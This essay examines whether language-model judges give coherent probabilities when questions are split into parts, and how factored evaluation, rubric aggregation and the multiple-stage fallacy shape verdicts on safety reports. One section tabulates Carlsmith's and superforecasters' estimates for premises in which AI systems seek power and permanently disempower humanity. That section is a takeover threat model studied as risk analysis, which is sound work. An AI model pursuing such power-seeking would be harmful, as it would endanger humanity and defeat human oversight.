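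Jev's excess could also have a cause that isn't specific to lists. In Costello and Watts's model of random errors, an error rate of 0.14 would turn an average of 0.333 into 0.380 and an average of 0.667 into 0.620. Jev's averages were close to these, at 0.380 for single labels and 0.624 for lists. Random errors can't be the actual cause, because Jev's answers changed by only 0.012 on average when the researchers repeated a question. But a fixed tendency to move answers towards one half would produce the same averages.

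The excess was concentrated in the difficult cases. When Jev gave a label a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, its probabilities for the statement and its denial added up to about 1.13. When it gave the label less than 0.1 or more than 0.9, they added up to about 1.01. A supervisor who uses separate answers to decide which reports need a closer look would therefore get the largest errors on the reports where the decision is least clear.

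### Does "not Z" count as a packed description?

Support theory predicts that "X or Y" will receive at least as much probability as "not Z", because "X or Y" names the possibilities that "not Z" leaves implicit. Both models instead gave "X or Y" less probability than "not Z". The difference was 0.050 for Jev and 0.063 for Qwen's first-token answers.

This is weak evidence against implicit subadditivity in these models, because every question in the experiment began with a paragraph that defined all three labels. Like an ordinary packed description, "not Z" names an event without listing what it contains. But X and Y were already in the prompt, so listing them introduced no new possibilities. Even in people, naming possibilities they already have in mind often has little effect.

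The word "not" could also have changed the answers. Two of the six labels, "contradiction" and "negative", already express a denial, so denying them creates a double negative. Jev's averages also suggest this problem. If the model moved all its answers towards one half at the rate that fits its single-label answers, the list of the other two labels and the denial should both have received about 0.62. The list did, but the denial received 0.67. On this reading, only the denial's higher figure needs a special explanation.

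The reversal also came mostly from one set of items. For the pairs of sentences, the list's probability was lower than the denial's by about 0.07 in Jev and 0.10 in Qwen. For the medical passages, the differences were about 0.01 in Jev and 0.003 in Qwen. If listing possibilities generally lowered a model's probability, the effect should have been clearer in both sets of items.

*Beyond Calibration* also used only one wording for each kind of question and tested only one ordinary language model, without reasoning. The difference between the two descriptions is about as large as Jev's other inconsistencies, so some of it may be general sensitivity to wording. Qwen's first-token answer was less reliable for nearly a third of the questions with lists, because it gave more than a fifth of the probability to replies other than "yes" or "no".

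Researchers could follow the experiments on people more closely by asking a model, in separate chats, for the probability that a report "contains an error" and the probability that it "contains a wrong figure, a misquoted source or any other error". They could then vary whether the listed errors were typical or far-fetched. Comparing "X or Y" with "not Z" is only a rough substitute for this test, so the result is only weak evidence against implicit subadditivity.

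### Direct and rebuilt judgments in seven models

*Beyond Calibration* asked about alternatives, but many decompositions first ask about a hidden condition and then ask what follows if it holds. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, October 2026) tested whether seven current models give the same answer when a question is split this way as when they are asked it directly.

In one of Potash's items, three sources report on whether a fictional textile plant will close. Some sources are careful and others careless, and the model sees how often each has been right before. It gives a direct probability that the plant will close. In separate chats, it gives the probability that one of the sources, a newspaper, is careful, and the probability of closure if the newspaper is careful and if it is careless. With the correct answers, the rebuilt judgment is

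0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

and 0.307 is also the correct direct answer. Because Potash generated the items from known probabilities, he could measure both whether a model's two judgments agreed and which was closer to the truth.

The table gives the results in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Near a probability of 0.5, a difference of 0.1 in log-odds is about 2.5 percentage points. The lean is positive if the direct judgment tends to be the higher of the two. (The columns average over slightly different sets of questions.)

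| Model | Average gap | Lean | Error of direct judgment | Error of rebuilt judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | −0.01 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | +0.01 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | +0.08 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | +0.05 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | −0.11 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | −0.07 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | +0.14 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

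For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the two judgments differed by less than two percentage points on average. The other models had larger gaps. If splitting a question inflated the total, as in explicit subadditivity, the rebuilt judgment would be higher for every model, giving a negative lean. It tended to be higher for Gemini and GLM but lower for Haiku, DeepSeek and Grok.

However, this kind of decomposition leaves little room for the inflation found in people. In every model, the probabilities that the newspaper is careful and that it is careless added up to almost exactly one, so the rebuilt judgment is close to a weighted average of the two conditional answers and can hardly exceed the higher one. The total has no such limit when someone adds separate answers for four possible causes.

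Potash also asked some of the questions in three wordings, to separate stable inconsistencies from answers that change with the phrasing. GLM and Gemini had the same average gap, but averaging over the wordings removed most of GLM's and left much of Gemini's. Haiku and DeepSeek also had clear persistent gaps, while GPT-6.1 Sol's was very small. In most of these models, the persistent gap varied across items much more than it leaned in one direction, so subtracting a fixed amount from every answer would not remove it.

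The gaps were close to zero when an item stated every number and had a simple structure. They were largest when an item gave its evidence only in words such as "usually" and asked about a claim made up of several smaller claims. On those items, the average gap reached 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku, or roughly 15 and 19 percentage points for a probability near one half. Safety reports are much more like those items than like tables of known frequencies.

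Neither judgment was consistently more accurate. Rebuilding reduced the average error for Gemini, made almost no difference for GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok, and increased the error for Haiku, DeepSeek, Opus and GLM. The models differed more on questions where the two judgments were more than 0.5 apart. Gemini's rebuilt judgment was closer to the truth on 64% of those questions, compared with 28% for Haiku, 38% for DeepSeek, and half for Grok and GLM. Opus had only four such questions and GPT-6.1 Sol only two, which is too few to show which judgment was more accurate.

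A large gap between the two judgments was still a useful warning, and a supervisor can measure it without knowing the right answer. In every model, the direct judgment's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large on the questions where the two judgments disagreed most as on the questions where they agreed closely. Some of this difference is unavoidable, since two judgments that are far apart can't both be close to the truth.

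### Rebuilding an answer through broad categories

Splitting a question can also go wrong because the judge understands a branch differently from the person who defined it, a problem unrelated to probability. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (Joy, 2026) found this with Jev and a small open model called Laya.

One of Joy's three datasets, CLINC150, contains requests to a digital assistant. There are 150 specific intents, such as paying a bill, grouped into ten broad categories, such as banking. Joy first asked each model to choose among all 150 intents. Separately, he asked it to choose a broad category, and then to choose an intent on the assumption that each category in turn was right. Multiplying the answers gives a rebuilt probability for every intent:

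P(pay bill) = P(banking) × P(pay bill, assuming banking)

Choosing the intent with the highest rebuilt probability had opposite effects on the two models.

| Dataset | Jev, direct | Jev, rebuilt | Laya, direct | Laya, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 91.0% | 68.1% | 23.1% | 44.4% |
| MASSIVE (requests to a voice assistant) | 83.3% | 66.9% | 23.8% | 33.0% |
| TREC (factual questions) | 72.2% | 60.4% | 28.8% | 34.4% |

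On CLINC150, Jev lost 22.9 percentage points of accuracy and Laya gained 21.3. Jev's losses came mainly from choosing the wrong broad category, which it did for 317 of the 1,000 requests. It chose the right category but the wrong intent for only 37. For example, Jev gave the correct intent a probability of 1.00 when asked directly about "can you help me pay my electricity bill". When asked for the broad category, it favoured "utility" and gave "banking" a probability of zero. The dataset puts bill payments under banking, so the rebuilt probability of the correct intent was also zero.

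Laya did poorly on the direct question, which required it to choose among 150 options at once. Shuffling the options changed its choice in 62% of comparisons. Rebuilding its answers from steps with fewer options corrected 337 of them and made 124 correct ones wrong. One of the corrected answers had classified a request to transfer seventy dollars as a greeting. Joy points out that the number of options, the instructions and the order all changed together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

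Greater accuracy did not always bring better calibration. On MASSIVE, rebuilding raised Laya's accuracy by 9.2 points, but the average gap between its confidence and its success rate rose from 0.05 to 0.12.

These results provide little evidence about subadditivity, because the models had to divide a total probability of one among the options they saw, so an excess could not show up as a total above one. Instead, probability moved between categories. On CLINC150, about 35% of Jev's probability and 59% of Laya's would have had to move for their answers about broad categories to match their answers about specific intents. A rubric with vague headings could cause similar errors, because a model that recognises a particular fault may still answer "no" when asked about the heading meant to cover it.

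### GPT-5 and people on the same questions

Most studies compare models with the rules of probability, but *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) compared GPT-5 with people. Shortly before the 2020 US presidential election, 553 participants answered 78 questions, such as how likely Joe Biden was to win Ohio, or to win both Ohio and Michigan. GPT-5 answered the same questions once for each participant, after receiving a short profile with that person's age, gender, education and home state.

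| Check | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two candidates winning one state: average distance of the total from 1 | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| Four possible results in two states: average distance of the total from 1 | 1.250 | 0.001 |
| Judged "A and B" more likely than A or than B | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Judged "A or B" less likely than A or than B | 57.5% | 18.7% |

The people's totals differed from one by 1.25 on average. Because a total can't be below zero, that average must come largely from totals well above one. The people showed the usual excess for a set of four possibilities, while GPT-5 showed almost none.

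The comparison probably makes GPT-5 look better than it should, because it could see its seven most recent answers. Each session began with the six questions about single states, so GPT-5 could still see its first five answers when it gave the sixth. After giving Trump a 70% chance in Ohio, it only had to subtract from 100 to answer for Biden. The people also answered these questions together, but their answers often didn't add up to 100%. The researchers showed GPT-5 its recent answers to imitate human working memory, but judges in factored evaluation often see only their own part of a question.

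GPT-5's remaining errors fit this explanation. Its probabilities for the four results in two states were almost perfectly consistent with one another, but nearly a fifth of its answers about "A and B" were higher than its answer for one of the two states alone. It had given the single-state answers at the start of the session, and most of them were no longer visible. GPT-5 also had information about who had won the election, although it was instructed to answer as if it didn't.

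The last row of the table is relevant to lists because it shows how often mentioning another way for an event to happen lowered its judged probability. An example is judging "Biden wins Ohio or Michigan" less likely than "Biden wins Michigan". This is inconsistent with support theory, but the people did it in more than half of their judgments. GPT-5 did it much less often.

### Forecasts that contradict one another

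When a model answers related questions in separate chats, nothing ensures that its answers are consistent. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) calls incoherence "the rule rather than the exception" in language models' forecasts. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that a 2025 study of forecasts found substantial inconsistencies even in models that reasoned at length, and that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

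*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) used bets to measure the inconsistency of 15 models. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees one side a profit, and it exists only if the probabilities behind the bets are incoherent. Each model saw a stock's returns over the previous 60 days and answered 14 questions about the next day's return, each in a separate session.

In one example, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that the return would fall in a range below zero, 0.3833 that it would fall in a range just above zero, and 0.8167 that it would fall in either range. Suppose a bet on each of these events pays one dollar if the event happens and is priced at the model's probability. Someone could buy the two separate bets for 78.33 cents and sell the combined bet for 81.67 cents. The payouts would always cancel, leaving a profit of 3.34 cents.

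The largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked ranged, on average, from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. A profit of 20 cents means that at least one of the model's probabilities would have to change by 20 percentage points to make the whole set coherent. The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, but the more coherent models were usually more accurate.

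A guaranteed profit doesn't show which way the probabilities were wrong. In the example, the parts added up to less than the whole, the reverse of explicit subadditivity. Andrews and Sarkar chose this example because it was particularly incoherent, so it doesn't show what is typical. Their results establish that splitting a question can change a model's answer, but not that splitting usually raises the answer.

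Random variation does not seem to be the main cause of the incoherence. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer on all five attempts for 95% of the questions, so averaging repeated answers improved its coherence only a little. Irrelevant remarks made its answers much less coherent, particularly when the user mentioned a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Telling the model to count how many past returns fell in each range and to start from those proportions also made its answers less coherent. Instructions to work in steps therefore don't guarantee that answers from separate sessions will be coherent with one another.

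Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, compared separate chats with a single conversation, using questions about future events. One of their checks gave three models two descriptions of the same event, the comparison needed to find implicit subadditivity, but the second description reworded the event instead of listing its parts. When the models answered in separate chats, more than half of the scenarios allowed a Dutch book for nearly every combination of model and rule. When all the related answers were given in one conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. These shares measure how often the models contradicted themselves, but not by how much or in which direction.

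### What reasoning and the answer format change

Reasoning helps most when the right answer can be calculated. Filbry and colleagues gave Gemma 4 31B the result of an experiment on a fictional protein and asked which of four proteins it was. The correct probability for the leading candidate was 0.967. The model answered 0.643 without reasoning and gave the exact figure with it. On a harder version that required a simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned as if it had run one and assigned a probability of 0.847 to a protein whose correct probability was 0.261. When it could run code, it answered 0.266.

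Longer reasoning does not by itself make separate answers agree. In Potash's experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent and used only about 400 and 500 tokens (short pieces of text) of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek V4-Pro used 16,900. Other differences between the models could explain that. But Potash also compared wordings of the same question within one model, and those that led to longer reasoning produced neither larger nor smaller gaps between answers. A model can reason carefully about each part and still interpret "usually" as 70% in one chat and 85% in another.

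The answer format can change even the direction of the error. Qwen's first-token answers for the three labels added up to 0.71, while the probabilities it wrote out added up to about 1.03. The second total is close to one only because it averages totals of about 0.91 for the pairs of sentences and 1.22 for the medical passages, so the direction of the error also depended on what the questions were about. Jev's probabilities always add up to one when it chooses among the labels in a single question, so a test in that format would have missed its excess.

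Verbal answers have a similar problem. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models what percentages they associate with words for probability. The models' averages for "likely" and "unlikely" added up to about 96%, compared with 85% for people. So if a judge says a report is "likely" to be right and "unlikely" to be wrong, a supervisor who converts those words into numbers could get probabilities that add up to less than 100%, even though the verdicts are consistent.

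Explicit subadditivity occurs in language models. Zhu and Griffiths found it in four early models, and *Beyond Calibration* found it clearly in Jev. In Qwen's first-token answers, the probabilities of the parts added up to slightly more than the probability of the list, while the overall total was too low. GPT-5 showed almost no excess when it could see its recent answers. The seven models in Potash's experiment showed no shared bias in either direction, though that kind of decomposition leaves little room for an excess. The evidence for implicit subadditivity is much weaker. The closest test found the reverse in both Jev and Qwen, but its comparison only roughly matches the experiments on people.

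The second premise therefore holds for some models when a supervisor adds up separate answers, but these experiments do not support it when a model reads a list and gives one verdict. The direction of the error also varies too much between models, formats and questions for a supervisor to assume that a model shares the human pattern. Before relying on a model as a judge, a supervisor would have to test it on the same kind of questions, in the same format, as in the actual reviews.

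## Factored evaluation: how errors in the parts carry into the verdict

A supervisor who splits a question must then combine the answers, and the same error in those answers can lead to too much trust or too little, depending on the rule for combining them. Suppose judges give slightly too high a probability to whatever the question names, as support theory predicts when the question doesn't list the alternatives separately. The argument will then look sounder than it is if the questions are about steps that must hold, and less sound than it is if they are about ways it could fail.

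### Multiplying, adding and averaging

Suppose a safety report's conclusion depends on five steps, each with a probability of 0.8 given that the earlier ones hold. The probability that all five hold is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 0.33. If the judges give each step 0.9 instead, the product is about 0.59, and the supervisor will wrongly think the argument is more likely than not to hold.

Suppose the supervisor asks about four mutually exclusive ways the conclusion could be wrong, each with a probability of 0.05, for a total of 0.20. If the judges give each one 0.10, the total is 0.40, and a report that deserves 80% confidence gets only 60%.

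Rubric scores are usually weighted averages. If every criterion should get 0.8 and the judge gives each 0.9, the overall score is 0.9 instead of 0.8, regardless of the weights or the number of criteria.

| How the supervisor combines the answers | Correct answers | Judges' answers | Correct result | Judges' result | The report looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies five steps that must all hold | 0.80 each | 0.90 each | 0.33 | 0.59 | sounder than it is |
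| Adds four ways to fail | 0.05 each | 0.10 each | 0.20 | 0.40 | less sound than it is |
| Averages the criteria of a rubric | 0.80 each | 0.90 each | 0.80 | 0.90 | sounder than it is |

When the verdict is a product or a sum, its error grows with the number of parts. If judges overestimate each of n steps by a factor f, the product is too high by a factor of f to the power of n. For example, if they give each of five steps a probability of 0.9 when the correct value is 0.8, f is 1.125 and the product is too high by a factor of 1.8. If they overestimate each of n ways to fail by an amount e, the sum is too high by n × e.

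Judges may instead, for example, pull their estimates towards one half, as in the noise model and the Bayesian sampler. With the error rate used earlier (d = 0.1), they would rate a step at 0.86 when the correct probability is 0.95, and a way to fail at 0.14 when it is 0.05. Multiplying five such steps then gives 0.47 instead of 0.77, and adding four such ways to fail gives 0.56 instead of 0.20. Both errors make the report look less sound, so a supervisor can't predict the direction of the error from the combination rule alone.

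A pull towards one half also makes the result depend on how many steps we split the argument into. Suppose an argument has a 0.80 probability of holding, and we divide it into equally strong steps.

| Number of steps | Correct probability for each step | Judge's average answer | Product of the judge's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
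| 10 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.10 |

The correct product is 0.80 in every row. No single answer in the last row looks unreasonable, since each is only ten points too low, but together they turn a fairly strong argument into one that almost certainly fails. (The pull works the other way for steps that deserve less than one half, so a chain of very weak steps would look stronger than it is.)

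### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, described this problem in 2016 and named it the multiple-stage fallacy. According to Yudkowsky, people commit it when they list the stages an outcome must pass through, assign each a probability, multiply the probabilities and get a small number that reflects the method more than the outcome's likelihood.

The main example is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* explains that Silver listed six stages, from an early "free-for-all" to an "endgame", and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave Trump about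 75%.

Yudkowsky blames three mistakes:

- **Stage probabilities that are too moderate.** People avoid figures close to 0% or 100%, so a long enough list of stages can make almost anything look improbable. The market's figure required something like 90% for one of Trump's last two stages and 80% for the other. Those numbers would have sounded overconfident, particularly to readers who know that people are often wrong when they feel 90% sure.
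- **Neglected conditioning.** Each probability should assume that all the earlier stages succeeded. A forecaster may know this and still fail to imagine how different the world would look if Trump had already won four times.
- **Omitted routes.** The outcome may not need every stage on the list. Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid a fight at the convention, which was the sixth.

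The example is weaker evidence than it looks. Both accounts concede that one surprising nomination can't show that 2% was unreasonable. The comparison with the markets avoids that problem, but the traders had more information. Silver's later stages assumed only that Trump would pass the first four, whereas traders in March also knew by what margins he had passed them and which rivals were left. This may explain some of the difference between 25% and 75%.

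Yudkowsky also criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) will work. Kaufman replied that each probability in the estimate was conditional on the earlier stages having gone well, and that he left out other routes because one was much more likely than the rest. He also wanted to see more cases of people using the method, and whether it had helped them, before anyone called it a fallacy.

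A commenter on the exchange explained why labelling the probabilities as conditional may not be enough. Kaufman's roughly 30 figures implied about a 3% chance that a person would be frozen and stay frozen. If that happened, it would probably have a cause, such as cryonics becoming a large and successful industry, that also made it more likely that someone would develop the technology to revive people. A careful forecaster would have to revise each later figure to account for earlier successes that they don't expect.

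Other commenters defended splitting questions. One, a participant in a large forecasting tournament called the Good Judgment Project, recalled that the best forecasters broke questions into stages all the time. This is an anecdote, but it fits the earlier finding that people estimate very uncertain quantities better by splitting them. Another commenter thought overconfidence was a bigger danger than the excessive caution Yudkowsky describes. Both errors can occur together, because caution about every stage produces an extreme conclusion. Someone who never goes above 90% for a stage can't give a ten-stage event more than 35%.

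### Six premises about power-seeking AI

The dispute became more important when Joseph Carlsmith used stages to estimate the risk that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he multiplied six conditional probabilities about systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, can make plans, and understand what they could gain from having power.

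The company Good Judgment later asked superforecasters, people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, to judge the same premises. Carlsmith reports the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Both sets of figures are several years old and are included here as examples of the method, not as current estimates.

| Premise, assuming the earlier ones | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
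|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
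| **Product** | **5%** | **0.2%** |

Carlsmith treated the 5% as imprecise. Low and high values for the premises gave estimates from about 1% to about 40%, and the central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on Carlsmith's mood and which considerations came to mind. By May 2022 Carlsmith's overall estimate had risen above 10%. Modest changes to the premises would be enough to produce that rise, since adding ten percentage points to each of the first five and five to the last gives almost 13%.

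Carlsmith anticipated the objections to multiplying the probabilities of stages, warning that people may treat premises as less correlated than they are, that reluctance to give very high probabilities makes the result depend on the number of premises, and that the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. To allow for the last possibility, Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two to the 5%.

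As a check, Carlsmith also split the argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This check is weak because Carlsmith was already used to thinking in terms of six premises and tried to keep the numbers consistent. Another version reversed the wording so that each premise described things going well. It couldn't reveal an inconsistency because each figure was simply 100% minus the original.

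With a less careful forecaster, reversing the wording could make a large difference. Suppose someone who would otherwise agree with Carlsmith adds five percentage points to the probability of whatever the question names. This person would arrive at a risk of 8.4% if asked about each step towards catastrophe, and 3.0% if asked about each way of avoiding it.

Carlsmith defends splitting mainly by arguing that the alternatives have faults too. A person who answers one broad question may overlook how many separate things have to happen, and some outcomes do depend on many conditions. A bias in one method of estimation doesn't show that another is better.

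Nate Soares also estimated the risk in stages. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares multiplied three probabilities to get 77%, then said this was probably too low because of the multiple-stage fallacy. But Soares thought the gap between 77% and Carlsmith's 5% was too large to blame on the method, and that the two of them must disagree about the facts. Multiplying stages doesn't force a small answer if the forecaster is willing to use high probabilities. Three equal stages give 77% if each has a probability of about 92%.

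The superforecasters' direct estimate of the probability that all six premises were true was 1%, five times the product of their estimates for the separate premises. The multiple-stage fallacy predicts a gap in this direction, but these figures are group medians, which can show such a gap even if no forecaster is inconsistent. Suppose three people judge two premises. One gives 0.9 and 0.2, another gives 0.2 and 0.9, and the third gives 0.2 for both. The median for each premise is 0.2, so the product of the medians is 0.04. But the median of the three people's own products (0.18, 0.18 and 0.04) is 0.18.

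Yudkowsky is right about the arithmetic, but these examples don't show how often people make the error. The effect of the error also depends on what the stages lead to. If they lead to a disaster, probabilities that are too moderate make the danger look smaller. If the stages are steps in an argument that a model is safe, the same error makes the model look more dangerous, and the supervisor may reject a good report.

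### People who each judge one step

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020) describes an experiment in which Ought tested whether people who each judged one step of an argument could together tell true claims from false ones. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. One example was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then chose quotes from the review to support the claim, even if it was false, and another expert chose quotes to undermine it.

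The judges worked from these extracts instead of the full review. Some saw only the claim, while others judged the claim in a single step using quotes for and against it. For the largest arguments, the expert also wrote subclaims, each with its own quotes. A judge then either rated one subclaim using its quotes or rated the main claim assuming the subclaims were true. At least four people judged each step, and every step had to pass.

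| What the argument contained | Average number of steps | Accuracy | Share of true claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 1 | 55% | 8% |
| Claim and quotes | 1 | 65% | 36% |
| Claim, subclaims and quotes | 4.2 | 69% | 42% |

The baseline is low because people who saw only the claim had no evidence to judge it by. The improvement from 55% to 65% therefore shows the benefit of evidence rather than of splitting. The further rise to 69% is a better measure of splitting, but with about 50 claims it could easily be chance. Ought says its results don't show a significant difference between 65% and 69%.

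The accuracy figures are also inflated, because Ought's researchers chose the rule for passing a step after seeing the data. The rule specified which of the judgments on a step to use (the median, say, or the lowest) and how high it had to be. They chose it separately for each kind of argument, so that few false claims would pass. Under three other rules, accuracy on the largest arguments was 67%, 59% and 55%.

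Judges tended to believe what they read. For most steps, their average probability was above 50%, even when the expert had written a false claim. The quotes are a more likely cause than a pull towards 50%, since an expert had picked them to support the claim. A pull towards 50% can't explain these averages, because it would raise a low probability to nearly 50% but not past it.

Ought's best setting for the largest arguments offset this optimism by requiring roughly the most sceptical judge of each step to give it at least 23%. Only one of the 25 false claims passed, but 14 of the 24 true ones failed. Under a more ordinary setting, which required the 25th percentile of the judgments to be above 50%, nine false claims passed and 12 true ones failed.

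Requiring every step to pass a cutoff can give a different verdict from multiplying the steps' probabilities. If five steps each get 0.6, they all pass a cutoff of 0.5, although their product is 0.08. Moderate doubts that would compound in a product therefore don't affect the verdict. But one mistaken low rating can cause a sound argument to be rejected, and this becomes more likely as the number of steps grows. If judges pass a sound step 90% of the time, independently of the other steps, a sound argument with four steps passes 66% of the time and one with ten steps passes 35% of the time.

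Some of the errors arose because the quotes left out context, not because of how judges handle probabilities. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotes, they were "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which could describe teenagers. Elsewhere the review made clear that they were older (one was a college graduate), but no short quote conveyed this. A perfectly coherent judge could reasonably give the claim more than 60% after reading the quotes and less than 10% after reading the review.

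In another case, four subclaims seemed to show that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The reviewer was actually glad that the film's artistic treatment of history had reached the world. Each subclaim sounded relevant, and judges missed that together they didn't establish the conclusion. The other expert couldn't point this out because rebuttals had to be quotes from the review. Judges overlooked missing evidence of this kind in eight of the nine false claims that passed under the ordinary setting.

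### Models that grade one criterion at a time

More recent systems give the parts to language models. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) grades AI agents' attempts to replicate 20 machine-learning papers. Grading one attempt could take an expert tens of hours. The researchers worked with the papers' original authors to write rubrics that divide each replication into smaller and smaller requirements, until an expert who knew the paper could check each one in under 15 minutes. A model then graded the resulting 8,316 pass-or-fail criteria one by one. Unlike Ought's judges, the model also saw the whole paper, neighbouring requirements and the most relevant files.

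Starace and colleagues tested several models as judges by comparing their marks with experts' marks on five partial replications. The judge they chose, o3-mini, was right 83% of the time, compared with 74% for GPT-4o and 48% for random marks. It was most accurate when judging whether the results matched those in the paper and least accurate when judging whether the code was correct. These models are now old. The test also had no judge that graded each replication as a whole, so it can't show whether the rubric made the verdicts better.

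Agreement on single criteria also doesn't tell us which way the total score is wrong. Suppose an attempt really meets a share q of the criteria, and the judge makes mistakes at the same rate d on met and unmet criteria. If the weights are equal, the average score is

q(1 − d) + (1 − q)d

This is the noise model's formula again, so good attempts score too low and bad ones too high. With d = 0.17, an attempt that met none of the criteria would score 17%. But three of the six agents in the main experiment averaged less than 5%, so the judge can't have been wrongly passing criteria that often. Part of the reason is that an attempt automatically got zero for many of the criteria if it had no script to run its code. The judge's errors evidently depend on the work it is grading, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show.

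Splitting a criterion can change the score even when every mark is correct. Suppose a replication meets three of four requirements. It scores 0 if the requirements form one pass-or-fail criterion, but 0.75 if they are four criteria with equal weights. Starace and colleagues wanted this effect because it gives agents credit for partial success.

Splitting a criterion can also change its weight by accident. If a checklist has four equally weighted criteria and a report fails only the one about stealth tests, it scores 0.75. If someone replaces that criterion with three narrower ones and the report fails them all, it scores 0.50. *PaperBench* avoids this by organising the criteria as a tree. Each requirement has a weight relative to the others on its branch, so dividing it further doesn't make it count for more.

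*PaperBench* averages everything, but some requirements are too important to be averaged. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a test of AI systems that search the web, marks some criteria as critical. If any of these fails, the branch above it scores zero. If they all pass, the branch gets the average of its non-critical criteria. (If every criterion on a branch is critical, all must pass.) In one task, the system has to find five pieces of furniture within a budget. Four correct pieces within budget score 0.8. Five correct pieces over budget score 0, whereas a plain average of the six criteria would give 0.83.

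The gate prevents a serious failure from disappearing in an average, but it also gives the judge's mistakes more influence on the verdict. Human checks of the judges in *Mind2Web 2* found them correct 99% of the time. The rubrics have 34 basic criteria on average and as many as 357. If a judge had an independent 1% chance of error on each criterion, it would make at least one mistake on 29% of answers with 34 criteria and 97% of those with 357. Most of these mistakes would barely change an average score. If every criterion were critical, one mistake could fail a perfect answer, and the judge could pass a flawed answer only by missing every flaw in it.

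The way a supervisor combines the marks therefore affects how criterion-by-criterion grading compares with a single overall grade. A rubric with many critical criteria will tend to produce lower scores than a whole-answer grader who gives credit for partial success. A rubric that only averages the marks will tend to produce higher scores than a grader who fails any answer with a serious flaw. A difference between the two scores is not evidence of a bias in probability judgment until someone has ruled out the simpler explanation that the two methods penalize flaws differently.

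### Changing only how finely a question is split

Starace and colleagues remark that the more reliable a judge is, the less finely a rubric needs to divide the task. This is because splitting a task makes each part easier to judge but also produces more answers that could be wrong.

The earlier argument, which has a 0.80 probability of holding, illustrates the trade-off. A judge with an error rate of 0.1 on the whole question answers 0.74 on average. Suppose the parts are easier and the error rate on each falls to 0.01. With five parts, the product is 0.76, slightly closer to 0.80. With 20 parts, it is 0.66, which is worse than the direct answer. A judge who already had an error rate of 0.01 on the whole question would answer 0.79 and gain nothing from splitting it.

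An experiment to find out where real judges stand would vary how finely a question is split and keep everything else the same. *PaperBench* contains a small experiment close to this. To save money, Starace and colleagues cut the rubric tree off at different depths and merged everything below the cut into larger requirements. The judge still read all the merged text but gave one score for each larger requirement. The difference between the merged and original rubrics resembles the difference in support theory between asking one question that contains a list and asking about each item separately.

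Starace and colleagues report detailed scores for only one submission. Cutting the rubric tree at its third level gave that submission nearly the same total as the full rubric, at a tenth of the cost, and the judge performed only slightly worse. The full rubric has 361 basic criteria, so most of the splitting seems to have made little difference to the total. However, the researchers call the results preliminary and also saw cases where grading with merged criteria worked badly.

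The experiment can't separate the effect of splitting from the effect of the answer format. The judge marked each small criterion pass or fail but scored each merged requirement between 0 and 1. A change in the total could come from the format, as it did when Qwen wrote out its probabilities instead of answering yes or no. The scores also measure how much of a paper an agent replicated, not how likely a claim is to be true. Two totals can match even if the judge passed different criteria.

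Ought asked for probabilities, and its arguments with and without subclaims supported the same claims. But some judges of the longer arguments could read more text, and the researchers chose different cutoffs for the two kinds of argument. They compared how often the verdicts were right. That comparison doesn't show whether splitting by itself raised or lowered the probability people gave the claim.

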